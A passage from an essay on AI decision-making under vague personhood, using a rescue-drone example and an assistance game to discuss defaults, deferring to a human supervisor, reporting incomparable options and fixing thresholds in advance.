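An AI that relies on super-truths needs a way to handle the questions they leave open, and the simplest is a default. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, an AI takes no action when it can't compare its options. This is sensible when waiting is harmless. But if the drone does nothing, it saves nobody, and every sharpening ranks that below saving the adult. Its default must therefore select between A and B. Sen uses the example of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide which of two haystacks was better, to argue that choosing either maximal option is better than choosing neither. He concedes that reasoning alone can't tell us which to choose. The drone could toss a coin, but many people would be appalled if it did so with 1,000 lives on one side. "Save definite persons first" is a more natural default, but it amounts to the truth-centric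 rule.

The AI could also ask somebody. Benavoli and colleagues study this in an assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a human's preferences but has to learn what they are. The robot can act at once, do nothing or leave the decision to the human. They argue that developers usually collect preferences wrongly, by making people choose between two answers even when those people can't compare them.

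In the drone case, suppose a supervisor has to say which rescue she prefers, and gives a weight *w* to the view that the two beings at 5 are persons. Saving them is then worth 2*w* to her and saving the adult is worth 1, so she chooses A whenever *w* is above one half. If *w* varies slightly around one half from day to day, her answers will vary too. An AI that assumes she has a single scale of value will treat this variation as error. In the game, a robot that is certain about her preferences and thinks she makes errors never leaves the decision to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to report that two options are incomparable. When people can do so, leaving the decision to a rational supervisor is never worse than the robot's other options. They also expect a robot that allows for several scales of value to be less certain and to ask more often, because several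 scales are harder to learn than one.

This solves the problem of learning from her, but not of deciding what to do. If she reports that she can't compare A with B, the AI learns only that her ranking has the same gap as its own, and asking her again won't fill it. In the version of the game with one scale of value, a robot that already knows her preferences has no reason to consult her if there is even a small penalty for communicating. A developer who still wanted the AI to ask would need a different reason, such as that a human ought to take responsibility for the decision. Her authority would then settle the matter, but her answer wouldn't show which option was better. To treat equal beings equally, the system would have to record her answer and apply it to later cases.

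That amounts to choosing a sharpening gradually, as in Williams's account of making up one's mind. Suppose a supervisor who cares only about the number of persons saved sends the drone to the adult rather than the 1,000 beings at 5. She has in effect chosen the threshold of 6 for every later case, though she was asked about only one rescue.

Developers could instead choose a threshold in advance, perhaps after public consultation. They would then be taking a side, but the system would keep every super-truth, treat equal beings equally and always give an answer. The choice would also be easier to criticise. If a company announced a threshold of 6, parents, doctors and courts could object that it was too high. They would be less likely to object to a system that "counts only those who are definitely persons", although in the model it would make the same decisions.
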